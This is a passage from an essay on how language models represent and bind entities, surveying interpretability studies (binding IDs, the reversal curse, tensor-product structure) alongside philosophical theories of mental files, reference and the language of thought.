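| What the state contains | Name of the route | Answer from the original list |
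|---|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | Positional | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Lexical | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | Reflexive | Pie |

In Gemma 2 2B, the positional route determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of a 20-group list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from groups near the right position. The other two routes are more precise and make up for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of group i:

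Yᵢ = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, the position that the positional route selects, and it is wider when p is in the middle of the list. Each term in square brackets is 1 for the group that its route selects (l for lexical, r for reflexive) and 0 for every other group. The weights w₂ and w₃ also vary with the position of that group. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, where 1 means identical. Using position alone gave 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

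How much a model relies on order depends on its architecture. In most of the models in this research, every layer uses rotary position encoding, which gives attention information about the distance between tokens. Some newer designs vary this encoding between layers, or leave it out of the layers that attend to the whole text. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 22 models and found that the positional route was the most common of the three in every model with the standard design and in none with the newer designs. Its share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4. In small models trained with the same settings, removing the encoding from the layers that attend to the whole text halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval, so the architecture seems to cause at least part of the difference.

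Even where order matters most, models may use the order of the facts rather than the order of the entities. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts about what people eat and measured how the state at the last token changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second. Zhou averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average to the last token's state when the question is about the first fact in a new list should make the model answer with the second. Across all switches between four facts, this method selected the intended fact 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B, while adding random vectors almost never did.

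Zhou then used texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but appears in the second fact. In at least 96% of cases in each model, the state for a question about someone in Carol's position was closer to the typical state for the second fact than to the typical state for the third. At this stage, the state seems to identify a statement that mentions Carol rather than Carol herself. Two statements about her would presumably have two addresses, whereas a mental file would keep everything about her together.

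### Two entities at one token

In the accounts so far, the information about each entity is at the tokens that describe it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested whether a single token can also carry information about other entities. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with four sentences per character implying one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They recorded the state of Qwen3-32B in layer 45 of 64 at the end of each sentence.

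An ordinary probe looks for a trait along the same directions wherever it occurs. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe allows for the possibility that "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" have different directions. It has four linear classifiers, or slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets at a given token:

p = softmax(Σ αₖ zₖ)

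Here zₖ is the list of scores that slot k gives the 15 traits, αₖ is the slot's weight, and softmax turns the total scores into probabilities. The researchers trained the slots and routers together without specifying what any slot was for.

One slot specialised in the character the text is currently describing, and another in the previous character. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of 0.11, so the slots read from almost unrelated directions. Accuracy over all characters and positions was 30% with one slot, 47% with two and 56% with four. Traits of earlier characters were harder to recover, except those of the first, which remained readable much later in the text.

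Bogdan and Lindsey then intervened on the model's states to find out how it uses the prior-entity slot. In one experiment, Alice comes just before Bob in a list, and Carol comes just before David. They made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, and patched the states at Bob's and David's sentences in the second list into the first. When the model was asked who came after Alice, its answer shifted towards David, which shows that it used the information about the previous character at those tokens. The slot also helps the model detect conflicts. Steering at Bob's trait to make the previous character seem "uncool" made the model more likely to report that two neighbours had opposite traits.

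But for simpler questions, the model relies on the current-entity slot rather than the prior-entity slot. It uses the current-entity slot at the tall character's own tokens to answer "Is anyone tall?" or to name that character. Patching the next character's tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe can read the trait from them. So whether the model uses a representation can depend on the question.

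This limit suggests that models should do poorly when a sentence requires them to store two relations at the same word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares", without writing out any reasoning first. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, succeeded most consistently. A model could score 75% by storing one relation per word and guessing the other, so scores up to that level are not evidence of success.

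Most models were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the names come last and each can hold its own relation. So the difficulty seems to come from the shared word. Researchers outside the companies don't know how the newer models overcome it, because they can't inspect the models' activations. The models might store both relations at one token, or put one on the next token.

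### Real, believed and fictional properties

A text can also give one entity conflicting properties, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." The model has to represent both colours and the context in which each applies. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces, and argued that beliefs, pictures, memories and hypotheticals all involve the same operation. Formal semantics usually treats them separately because different inferences are valid in each.

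Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, looked for such a shared operation in three small models from different families. When a text mentioned the cup again, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B read the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted colour with 94%, where chance was 25%. To find the part of the state that selects between the colours, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small set of directions so that transplanting only the part of a state along those directions would switch the answer to the painted colour. Four directions switched it every time, but a single random direction already switched it 58% of the time, so only the improvement over 58% counts as evidence.

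A set of directions trained on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, could also control the answer for beliefs, films and past events. Steele and colleagues measured this transfer on a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control. Qwen scored 0.73, Pythia 0.89 and Falcon3 0.71, all above the threshold of 0.7 that the researchers had set in advance for a shared mechanism. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well.

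They describe the mechanism as a router that selects values from a shared slot. The router is at the token where the model looks up the property, and the slot is at the word for the property. In related work that they summarise, directions that control a believed colour had 89% to 95% of their usual effect on the real one. So the model seems to store both colours in the same format and to track separately which context each belongs to. Nested contexts, such as what Alice used to believe, use the same slot but a new router. The models often treated what someone might believe as what they do believe.

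The state for an entity in a context was close to the sum of two parts, one for the entity and one for the context, which together explained 92% to 95% of the variance. This could mean that the model represents one cup with two colours rather than two cups. But the texts use the word "cup" both times, so the entity part may represent only the word.

A better test would use different names for the same thing. Suppose Bob is the auditor, and Alice trusts the auditor but doesn't know that the auditor is Bob. She may not say that she trusts Bob. Philosophers call such contexts referentially opaque, and this opacity is a main reason for treating belief as special. Steele and colleagues found that belief was no more distinct from the other contexts than those contexts were from each other, but the study did not test cases like this one.

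### Where an object is and how a question presents it

The left-or-right experiment that Paperno interprets in terms of sense and referent is a more direct attempt to separate facts about an object from the way a question presents it. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) gives the full results. The question is whether a target object is to the left or right of a reference object. Exchanging the two objects either in the picture (a location swap) or in the question (a role reversal) reverses the correct answer.

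Models often answered one question in a pair correctly and the other incorrectly. On a set of photographs, one version of LLaVA-1.6 answered 89% of the original questions correctly, but it got both questions in a pair right only 81% of the time for role reversals and 78% for location swaps.

To find a position ID, the researchers recorded the state at an object's name in the question, such as "red circle", and subtracted the average state for all red circles. They then averaged the results over all objects in the same location. To move an object from left to right, they added the difference between the two IDs to the state at its name:

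h + α(ID_right − ID_left)

They moved the other object the opposite way. At each model's most effective layer, this produced flip rates from 75% in LLaVA to 94% in InternVL3.5. Random directions and IDs with shuffled labels had much weaker effects. When a written description replaced the picture, the highest flip rates were 54% to 87%. In the text-only language models that these systems build on, they were 46% to 65%.

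Song and colleagues found the role direction by comparing an object's state when it was the target with its state when it was the reference. They averaged over two wordings that mention the objects in opposite orders, so the direction can't just represent which object came first. Pushing both objects' states towards the wrong role made the correct answer less likely. Strengthening the correct roles made answers to role reversals 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points more consistent across all nine combinations of model and input on the photographs.

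The paper describes only locations and roles. Paperno interprets these in Frege's terms, on the grounds that changing the scene changes the location but not the role, and changing the question does the reverse.

This doesn't yet separate sense from reference to an individual. The method for finding position IDs deliberately removes the object's identity, so a red circle on the left has the same ID as a blue square in that position. The ID therefore doesn't follow the referent, since it would stay the same if the square replaced the circle and would change if the circle moved. Scenes with two identical red circles would be more informative, because a model could tell them apart only by keeping track of which was which.

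A difference in role is also unlike the difference in Frege's original examples. "The morning star" and "the evening star" present Venus differently even when they have the same role in a sentence, while "the red circle" presents its object in the same way whether it is the target or the reference. Role is therefore not a second way of picking out the circle, though it may well be part of the sense of the whole question.

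Paperno proposes an experiment that comes closer to this. The target would always be the same red circle, but a third object would determine whether "the circle" is enough to identify it or "the red circle" is needed. Researchers could then check whether the model selects the object before it selects a description.

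## Do these representations work like mental files?

Since the 1970s, some philosophers have compared the way people think about particular things to a filing system. A person opens a mental file when they meet or hear about someone, then adds information about that individual to it. The file persists while its contents change. Two files can merge when their owner learns that they are about the same person, and one file can split when it turns out to mix up two people. Entity cells and binding IDs seem to function in some of these ways in language models. If the comparison holds, it also suggests that these representations refer to the person or thing their information came from, as mental files do, and not to whatever the information fits best.

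### What files are meant to explain

*Mental Files* (Goodman 2024) traces the idea to Frege's problem of how "the morning star is the evening star" can be informative. In 1974, P. F. Strawson answered by picturing a machine that keeps one card for each thing it has information about. The machine records an ordinary new fact by adding an entry to a card, but it records an identity by replacing two cards with one that bears both names and discarding the duplicate entries.

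Files also explain how beliefs combine. In an example from Kent Bach, someone believes that Dick Holloway was in their third-grade class and that Dick Holloway said the largest number was infinity twelve. They can conclude that a classmate said this only if they take both beliefs to be about the same person. Adding a belief that the two Holloways are identical would not be enough, because the thinker would also have to take the Holloway in that belief to be the one in the other two. At some point, thinkers must treat beliefs as being about the same thing without a separate belief that they are. Philosophers say that an inference that does this trades on identity. Keeping the beliefs in one file is one way to do this.

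In 1980, John Perry used files to explain what it is to keep believing something. He imagined a teacher who makes a card for each student on the first day of class, with entries such as "has on a red sweater". The teacher later changes this entry to "once wore a red sweater" and erases the note of where the student was sitting. It is still that student's card because a causal chain links each version to the one before, going back to the teacher's first sight of the student.

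François Recanati's book, also called *Mental Files* (2012), adds an account of reference. A file depends on what Recanati calls an epistemically rewarding relation, one through which the file's owner gains information about an object, such as seeing it or hearing about it from others. The file refers to that object, whatever the file contains. A file that lists Obama as born in Kenya, never married and president for one term still refers to him, and in principle every entry could be false.

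Goodman disputes part of this, arguing that some files could contain a privileged description that fixes what they refer to. So finding something like a file in a model would not by itself show that the file refers in the way Recanati describes.

### Files without folders

The file is a metaphor, and critics complain that the theory never gets beyond it. File theorists often say that a name labels a file, but Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, agree with the philosopher Aidan Gray that this is at best a placeholder for an explanation. Taking the metaphor literally also causes problems. A concept of Dick Holloway is usually thought to be part of the belief that he was in the class, but if the concept is a file containing beliefs, the belief is part of the concept. It is also unclear whether the belief that Holloway lived three doors down from Bach belongs in Holloway's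 file, Bach's file or both.

Goodsell (2013) concludes in the thesis *Mental Files* that the file metaphor is unhelpful, and proposes instead that two pieces of information share a file at a given time if the thinker can take for granted, when reasoning, that they are about the same thing. Goodman and Gray argued in 2022 that people do mental filing but that the theory doesn't need mental files. Strawson had already offered a map as an alternative to the cards. Each known object is a dot, like a station on a railway map, and lines connect it to its properties and to other dots. Caesar's baldness and his love for Brutus are then represented by two lines from the same dot, rather than as contents of a file.

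This version is easier to test on a neural network, which contains nothing like a folder. The test is whether the model treats separate pieces of information as being about one thing.

### One store for each object

Binding IDs fit the map better than the folder for entities that a text introduces, because each fact stays at its own word and only a tag connects it to the person. The tag marks two states as being about the same person without a separate statement that they are, which is what Bach wanted from a file. But the basic experiments use only one fact per person. Nobody seems to have tested whether a second fact about the same person, later in the text, gets the same tag, as the theory predicts, or a new one, as Zhou's results suggest.

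The best evidence that a model has a single store for each entity it learned about in training is that suppressing one entity cell in Qwen2.5-7B can impair recall about that cell's entity without impairing recall about others. Most of these cells also survived further training, though this would be stronger evidence if the training had changed what the model knew about the entities. However, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a cell, which is evidence against a separate store for each entity. Activating that cell and asking for a mayor and then for a coach would help to show whether the model has two stores under one label or has confused the city with the club.

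### Pooling information across names

A mental file collects information about an object under every name its owner connects with it. Researchers who edit facts in models have a test for this, which *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls subject aliasing. They change one fact about an entity and then ask for it under another name. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of the musician Prince. After an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should name that person as the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson and of the founder of Paisley Park Records. *UniEdit* (2025) has a test closer to trading on identity. The model is edited so that two facts have the same answer, and it must then say whether the two descriptions refer to one entity.

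Unedited models seem to pool information about an entity better across variant spellings of its name than across names that have little in common. *LMEnt* (2025) compares training texts that name an entity outright with texts that use an alias or a pronoun. It suggests that the form of the mention affects how well a model learns a fact, whereas a perfect filing system would store the fact in the same place either way.

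A model can pool information poorly and still have mental files. According to the theory, someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star should have two files on Venus. Similarly, a model that stores information about Saski Baskonia and Taugrés separately may not have learned that they are the same club. A model would count against the theory if it answered that the two names refer to the same club but still gave a different founding date for each.

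### Learning that A is B but not that B is A

The clearest mismatch with the theory is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues named in 2023. A model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the problem, for any relation R with an inverse R⁻¹, as learning A R B but failing to produce A when given B and R⁻¹. Identity is a special case because it is its own inverse. Strawson's machine would record a marriage on both people's cards, but the model seems to record it only on Tom's.

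*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that the ordinary sentences models learn from are rarely reversible. For example, comparing mental illness to physical illness makes a different point from comparing physical illness to mental illness. This could explain why models don't treat relations as reversible by default, but not why they fail to learn reversals from examples. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions to teach them that the relations were reversible, and withheld the reverse direction only for the test facts. Models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next token, still scored close to zero on the withheld direction.

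The failure seems to depend on names. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, gave each entity its own input vector in place of a name, and ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts. The models scored from 0.81 to 0.98 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When the entities had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0%.

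A transformer can reverse facts if it starts with one representation per entity. When it is given names instead, it has to build its own representations, and Wang and Sun think it ends up with two per entity that it fails to connect. The lower layers form one for Tom Smith as the person the model is reading about, and the upper layers form another for him as the answer it is about to give. To test this, they trained a model to predict the next entity's representation rather than its name, so that both roles share one representation. This model could reverse facts. The method requires knowing in advance where in the network the entity representations will be, so it is more useful as evidence for their explanation than as a general solution.

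Other training methods also help. Coda-Forno and colleagues hid parts of each fact and trained models to fill them in, so the models sometimes had to produce the first entity from the second. After this training, BERT-Large scored 86% on reversed questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B scored 45%. When training never hid the first entity, both models scored 0%.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a single stored fact behind the two directions and found little sign of one. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to an unrelated one. They conclude that the models store two entries. This doesn't count much against mental files, because Strawson's machine also makes two entries. The model was also about to produce a different name in each of the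 states they compared, so we should expect some distance between them. But a model needs separate training to make the second entry, which doesn't fit the theory.

### Mixing up people with similar names

A filing system should also keep different people apart, and Wang and Sun show why ordinary training makes this difficult. Let a and b be a network's representations of two people, and α and β the neuron activations that produce them. In a simplified layer, one training step on both people changes a by

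Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

Here L is the model's error and η is the step size. The first term is the correction meant for a. The second is the correction meant for b, which also changes a when the two people activate some of the same neurons. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so a receives b's correction at half the strength of its own. Similar names make this overlap more likely.

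Ten people normally shared each first name and each surname. With 20 people per name, some of the deeper versions of the redesigned model dropped to nearly zero on reversed facts. Wang and Sun improved performance a great deal by adding a memory layer that gives each full name almost separate storage. But that layer is built on the assumption that every name belongs to one entity, and they expect it to cause problems when an entity has several names. In this design, there seems to be a tradeoff between keeping different people separate and pooling the names of one entity.

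These were artificial names in small models, and the interference affects learning rather than finished representations. The interference is a reason to expect models to conflate some real people with similar names, but these results don't measure whether they do.

### Inferences that take identity for granted

Bach's point about inference suggests a two-step test. Suppose a model learns from one document that Ann's employer is Bob, and from another that Bob was born in Lima. To say where Ann's employer was born, it has to treat the Bob in both facts as the same person. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts of this kind. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance at combining them when they had to answer immediately. When they could write out the steps, they did well.

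Writing out the steps changes what the test measures. Once the model has written "Bob", the repeated name connects the two facts, as a repeated letter does in logic. The text then supplies the presumption that both facts are about one person, so the model doesn't need an internal file for that.

Models can do better with facts from their original training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) measured how often models that knew two facts could combine them without writing out the steps. The best models succeeded over 80% of the time when the linking entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. People probably don't keep mental files on years, so the figure for countries is a fairer test of whether models have something similar. A model could have something like a file on France without having one on Bob.

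Models can also have difficulty using facts stated in the prompt. One task in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks for a birth year that takes two steps to work out. None of the models trained for the paper, which had up to 8 billion parameters, reliably beat random guessing (33.3%), though the largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no background text. These models are small by current standards, and the paper predicts that the ability will emerge only at larger scales.

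### Merging files and false contents

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model merges its representations of two people when it learns that they are the same person. One could train a model on separate facts about two invented people, Vera and Nina, and then on a single sentence saying that Vera is Nina. The theory's prediction is less clear. Recanati (2014) argues in *Mental files and identity* that judging two things to be identical usually links their files, so information can flow between them. It merges the files only if they are "encyclopedia entries", general files not tied to one way of getting information.

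If the files merge, the states for the two names should become one cluster, and suppressing that cluster should remove facts learned under either name. If the files are only linked, the states should stay distinct, but the model should be able to use each name to retrieve facts learned under the other. The reversal curse suggests that the link might work in only one direction, which neither merging nor free exchange between linked files would produce. The model might then answer questions about Vera with facts about Nina, but not the other way round.

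Researchers also don't seem to have tested a model after replacing everything it has learned about an entity with falsehoods. Yona and colleagues took a small step in that direction by searching for a vector that, when added at Obama's name, would make the model name a different wife for him, while penalising changes to six other facts such as his birthplace and party. A full test would replace all the facts with falsehoods, then check whether the Obama cell still gave access to those falsehoods.

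If it did, the store would have survived, but it might no longer be about Obama. If descriptions determine reference, the store would now be about whoever fits the new facts, or about nobody. The experiment can't settle whom the store is about without a theory of reference.

### SmartCredit and Lucie

Cappelen and Dever try to supply one by adapting mental files to AI. Their example is an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, which learned to assign credit scores by imitating human assessors on millions of old cases. It gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage because she is high risk. They ask why this output is about Lucie.

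Lucie's name plays almost no part in SmartCredit's calculation. The system works from an enormous collection of information, C, about income, payments, social media activity and so on. On the simplest reading, its output is only a description: something that satisfies C is high risk. The bank then assumes that Lucie satisfies C.

This reading has the advantage that SmartCredit needs no way of referring to individuals, but it relies on an assumption by the bank that nobody can check. C may involve so many properties and connections, including some that human languages can't express, that no one could understand it. Some of the information in C will probably also be false of Lucie. If C includes someone else's late payment, for example, then strictly speaking Lucie doesn't satisfy C, and it is unclear whether the output has anything to do with her.

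Cappelen and Dever therefore suggest treating C as a file. They follow Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that people associate with it. In their version, a system can refer to whatever object was the dominant causal source of information it received in training. Most of C comes from Lucie, so the output is about her, and the late payment is wrongly attributed to her.

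The account needs a small change to cover information a system receives after training. SmartCredit learned from other people's cases and received Lucie's data only when she applied. For a language model, the account would likewise have to cover both Obama, who is the source of much of its training text, and an Alice who first appears in a prompt.

An account of what these representations refer to also has to say which causal connections count, because a neural network doesn't see or hear in the way people do. Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from Timothy Williamson, which is to choose the interpretation that gives the thinker the most knowledge. Suppose Alex believes that faces reveal character, looks at Bea, and decides that she is honest, brave and musical. She is none of these, but a stranger in New Zealand is all three. If we chose the interpretation that made most of Alex's beliefs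 true, Alex would be thinking about the stranger. On Williamson's principle, Alex is thinking about Bea, since Alex can at least know that she is standing there.

Cappelen and Dever change whose knowledge counts by choosing the interpretation that gives the most knowledge to the people interpreting the system. They argue that people attribute content to AI systems in order to learn from them.

### Turnip

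On Evans's account, a name's referent can change. In his example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first, their uses of the name still refer to the man who left. As they see more of the newcomer, information from him comes to dominate what they associate with the name, and eventually "Turnip" refers to him. Evans thought that Kripke's theory, which traces a name back through a chain of uses to its introduction, couldn't explain this change.

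Suppose that a language model learns about Turnip from the village newspaper. In the first round of training, 900 sentences about Turnip are based on A's life. In later rounds, another 2,100 are based on B's. By a simple count, B is now the source of 70% of the information, so the model's representation refers to B. If the representation still includes the information that Turnip grew up in the village, that information is now false, because it was true of A but isn't true of B.

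Evans thought that dominance depends on the importance of the information as well as its amount. If each sentence about A's childhood and family has three times the weight of a sentence about B's shopping, the totals are 2,700 for A and 2,100 for B, and the name still refers to A. If it has only twice the weight, A's total is 1,800, which is less than B's 2,100, and the name refers to B.

All this assumes that the model has a single store for "Turnip". It might instead form separate states for A and B, as models do for the two Georgias, and each state could have its own referent. Researchers could test this by training a model on these texts in order and checking at intervals whether one cluster moves or a second appears.

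### Who decides which source is dominant?

Cappelen and Dever think that dominance, including the weights in the Turnip example, probably depends on what interpreters care about. They allow that a change in people's interests can change a file's referent even if the file stays the same. In one of their examples, a system that assesses the US economy gradually comes to focus on data from California. Whether its output is about the US or California may depend on whether its users prefer general knowledge or more accurate knowledge of one state. In another, police give an AI system data about a suspected crime family. Whether its verdict of "guilty" is about the family or its members may depend on what the police intend to do with the information.

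The obvious objection is that reference is then no longer a fact about the system. A historian interested in Turnip's childhood and a shopkeeper who wants his bill paid could assign different referents to the same state of a model, and both could be right. This is hard to accept when the referent matters to someone else. If a model is planning to harm Turnip, either A or B is in danger, and which one shouldn't depend on what interests the people reading the model's states.

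Cappelen and Dever accept the dependence. They think the point of attributing content is to gain knowledge, so it is natural for the content to vary with the kind of knowledge people want. They also allow that interpreters with other aims, including AI systems, might use other principles. The position is consistent, but it doesn't help A or B.

The problem is smaller when almost all the information has one source. If 950 of 1,000 sentences come from A and the rest from B, each sentence from B would need more than 19 times the weight of one from A for B to dominate, and few interpreters would have a reason to weight them that way. Lucie and Obama are probably both cases of this kind.

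In mixed cases, the weights could come from the model rather than its interpreters, because interventions can estimate how much each piece of information affects what the model does. If the plan to harm Turnip depends on where B lives and what B looks like, and changing the information about A makes no difference, then the plan targets B. Cappelen and Dever deny that a system's internal workings can reveal its content, but here those workings would only determine how much each source counts. The referent would still be the person the information came from.

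## Do models have a language of thought, and would it settle reference?

The language of thought is meant to explain how a mind combines what it represents into whole thoughts, whereas mental files are meant to explain how it keeps its information about one thing together. Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in inner symbols, which combine by rules as words do in sentences. On this theory, someone who thinks that Alice trusts Bob has an inner symbol for Alice, one for Bob and one for trusting, arranged so that Alice is the one who trusts. Reasoning depends on the form of these inner sentences, so a mind can derive Q from "P or Q" and "not P" whatever P and Q are about.

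If language models work this way, their entity representations are inner names. That would explain how a model can use one representation of Alice in many thoughts, but it might not explain why the representation refers to her.

### The argument from systematicity

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they lacked systematicity. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system has this property automatically, because it builds both sentences from the same parts and rule. A network that learns each sentence as a separate pattern could learn one without the other. A network could implement a symbol system, but then the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware.

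*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that some networks are more systematic than they allowed and that people are less systematic than they claimed. Large language models have made the first reply much stronger. They can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, even though such a poem is unlikely to be in their training data. They still have lapses; for example, a misspelling can change how a model responds to a dangerous request. But systematic behaviour doesn't show that a model has inner symbols, so the question now is what its vectors contain.

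### How one vector can hold a sentence

If the vector for a sentence were the sum of the vectors for its words, "Alice trusts Bob" and "Bob trusts Alice" would have the same vector. Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. Each item, or filler, has a vector f, and each role in the sentence has a vector r. For each filler, the network multiplies every number in f by every number in the r for its role, which gives a grid called the tensor product, f ⊗ r. It then adds up the grids.

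Suppose Alice is (1, 2), Bob is (3, 1), the role of truster is (1, 1) and the role of trusted is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences are:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bob | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Bob trusts Alice | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

We can find the truster in the first sentence by multiplying each row by the truster vector, adding the results and halving them. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is Alice. No number in the grid represents Alice alone, but a later layer can still recover her vector exactly.

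Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this is not real structure. The word "Alice" is physically present in the written sentence "Alice trusts Bob", so it can have effects of its own. In Smolensky's grid, they argued, Alice's vector is only something one could compute. This objection was hard to test at the time, but researchers can now edit one part of such a vector and observe the effects.

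### Six marks of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defended Fodor's hypothesis in *The Best Game in Town*, which appeared in 2022. They list six properties of a language of thought:

- Discrete constituents: one part of a representation can be removed without removing the others, as "pink" can from "pink square".
- Role-filler independence: Alice's symbol is the same whether she trusts or is trusted, and each role is the same whoever fills it.
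- Predicate–argument structure: a predicate such as "trusts" applies to particular things to form something true or false.
- Logical operators: there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity: many kinds of inference can use the representations automatically.
- Abstract content: a symbol can represent bottles in general, without any particular shape or colour.

They don't require all six properties, but expect them to occur together. There is some evidence that language models have the fourth. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that language models came closer than symbolic models with built-in logic to the way people learn logical rules. The first three properties matter most for entities.

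### Can one part change while the rest stays the same?

The most extensive evidence on discrete constituents comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They fitted a formula to the vectors inside a network:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

This is Smolensky's sum, stretched by a matrix W and shifted by a constant b. They chose the fillers and roles in advance and used training to find the vectors for each. They then replaced the network's own vectors with the formula's output. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they did this at every layer for the variable parts of the input, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With the best choice of roles, accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on every task.

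They also edited single parts by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. For example, changing the 3 in "−2 + 3 × −4" to an 8 should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. This answers much of Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, since the parts have separate effects even though no number in the representation belongs to just one of them.

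The edits also suggest that an entity's identity is represented fairly locally, while its role in the sentence is spread across tokens. Editing the vectors at an item's own token was usually enough to change which item was present. Edits that moved an item to a different role worked much less well unless they also changed the vectors at other tokens.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports another candidate for discrete parts, in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Few of these directions are strongly active at once, and many parts of the network can read them. Without them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning, which also suggests some inferential promiscuity. But the basic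 method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss most full names, including "Golden Gate Bridge".

### Is Alice's symbol the same in every role?

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that tensor products fail the second test, because multiplying a filler by a role doesn't preserve the filler. Trained networks raise a stronger version of this worry, because a network might learn one vector for "Alice as truster" and an unrelated one for "Alice as trusted".

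McCoy and colleagues tested this by withholding some combinations when they fitted their formula. For example, they might leave out every case where "scientist" is the subject of a sentence. If the network stored each combination separately, the formula could not predict the missing vectors. With n missing combinations in an example, it could only order them at random, which would be correct 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three. The formula did much better than this on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all except arithmetic. This is good evidence that the network combines fillers and roles in a regular way.

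The network itself had been trained on those combinations, though, and McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often fail on new ones. Kim and Linzen had earlier found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. A model might therefore have a reusable symbol for Obama, who appears in every role in its training data, but not for someone who appears in only one. The reversal curse also counts against full independence, if Wang and Sun are right that models form one representation of a person when processing text about them and a separate one when about to output their name.

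Other experiments tested for roles that don't depend on particular words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave Llama-3-70B two examples of a pattern, ABA or ABB, made of random tokens, and asked it to complete a third. It was right 95% of the time. To separate the role from the token, they compared examples such as "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". Both end in "cup", which has role A in the first and role B in the second. By patching between such prompts, they identified three groups of attention heads. Those in early layers turn tokens into roles, those in middle layers predict the next role, and those in late layers retrieve the token that has that role.

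Whether such mechanisms develop seems to depend on the training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns. They then swapped the estimated vectors for A and B and measured how often the answer changed to the one the other pattern requires. This flip rate was 98% when any token could appear in either role during training, but close to zero when each token always appeared in the same role. A network without attention also reached 100% on varied data, so the transformer design isn't necessary.

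Li and Webb also trained networks to match entities with attributes, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall". Swapping binding IDs worked 100% of the time when the same tokens could serve as entities and as attributes, but only 44% of the time when each token was always one or the other. Ordinary text is closer to the second case, because "Alice" is almost never an attribute. Real models may still develop binding IDs because their data varies in many other ways.

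These networks had no symbols before training. *Language and Thought* (2025) treats the success of language models as proof that a system can learn a language without already having a language of thought, which Fodor thought was impossible.

### Who did what to whom

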